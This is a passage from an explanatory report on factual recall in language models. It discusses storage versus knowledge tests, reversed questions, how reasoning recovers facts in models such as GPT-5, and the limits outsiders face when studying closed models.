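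The definitions exaggerate this pattern, because a fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. Suppose a model has an 89% chance of passing any test about a rare fact, and the tests are independent. It would then have "stored" 99% of such facts and "known" 63%, even though recalling a fact was no harder than completing the original passage. Real tests about the same fact aren't independent, since a model that misses one wording is more likely to miss another, so the distortion must be smaller than this. But some of the gap between storage and recall comes from the stricter requirement for knowledge.

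Two other results are harder to explain in this way. One concerns questions that reverse the order in which the source mentions two things. For example, the source names a band and then a club, and the question gives the club and asks for the band. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the original order and 74% when asked in reverse. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than those in the original order for any of the 13 models and were easier for nine, so the models could recognise answers that they failed to produce.

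The other result is that, in models designed to reason before they answer, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known, and at most 20% of those that weren't stored. If reasoning only gave the model more chances to guess, the gap should be smaller. Calderon and colleagues also found that reasoning made answers to the same question more consistent, which is further evidence against lucky guesses. They say a model might sometimes derive the answer from other facts, but think this unlikely for questions as simple as where a band first played.

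This may explain why thinking raised GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA from 46.0% to 55.0%. If both settings use the same underlying network, the model gained those nine points without storing any new facts. For 10–20% of the facts in the benchmark, the strongest models could give the right answer only after reasoning, so a model that abstained as soon as direct recall failed would withhold answers it could have found.

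The study doesn't show whether models decline to answer when recall fails. The prompts asked for only a short answer, and the grading left out responses that didn't attempt one.

### What outsiders cannot check

Calderon and colleagues tested models with questions and answers because they had no access to the weights or training data of most frontier models. Their storage figures therefore describe finished chat models. Kaplan and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can make a model lose facts it knew. Without the base version of GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, we cannot tell how many of the few missing facts were lost in fine-tuning.

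The same problem affects the three rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro abstains far more than Gemini 3 Pro, but only Google can say whether this comes from SFT, preference tuning, reinforcement learning or a standing instruction to the model. Developers of closed models mostly don't release token probabilities or activations, so outsiders can't repeat Huang's count of confident errors on these models or train a probe. They can only use repeated sampling, which misses many confident errors.

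Information about the data and the models is also incomplete. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gives Google no credit for disclosing which of its products supplied usage data for training. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page listed a card for Gemini 4 Argon but none for Carbon. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models, so the GPT-5.6 Sol in Astra's system card may not be the version users first had.

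Comparisons between training stages therefore rest on open models such as Tülu 3, Zephyr and OLMo, most of them with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their results may not carry over unchanged to closed models. In Calderon's benchmark, the number of facts that Gemma 3 27B had failed to store was several times the number for GPT-5, so the failure studied in experiments on missing knowledge is much rarer in the strongest models, at least for facts from Wikipedia. Yeom and colleagues also found that larger chat models made certain errors with more confidence. If that trend continues in closed models, their remaining errors could be harder to catch than those in the models outsiders have been able to examine.
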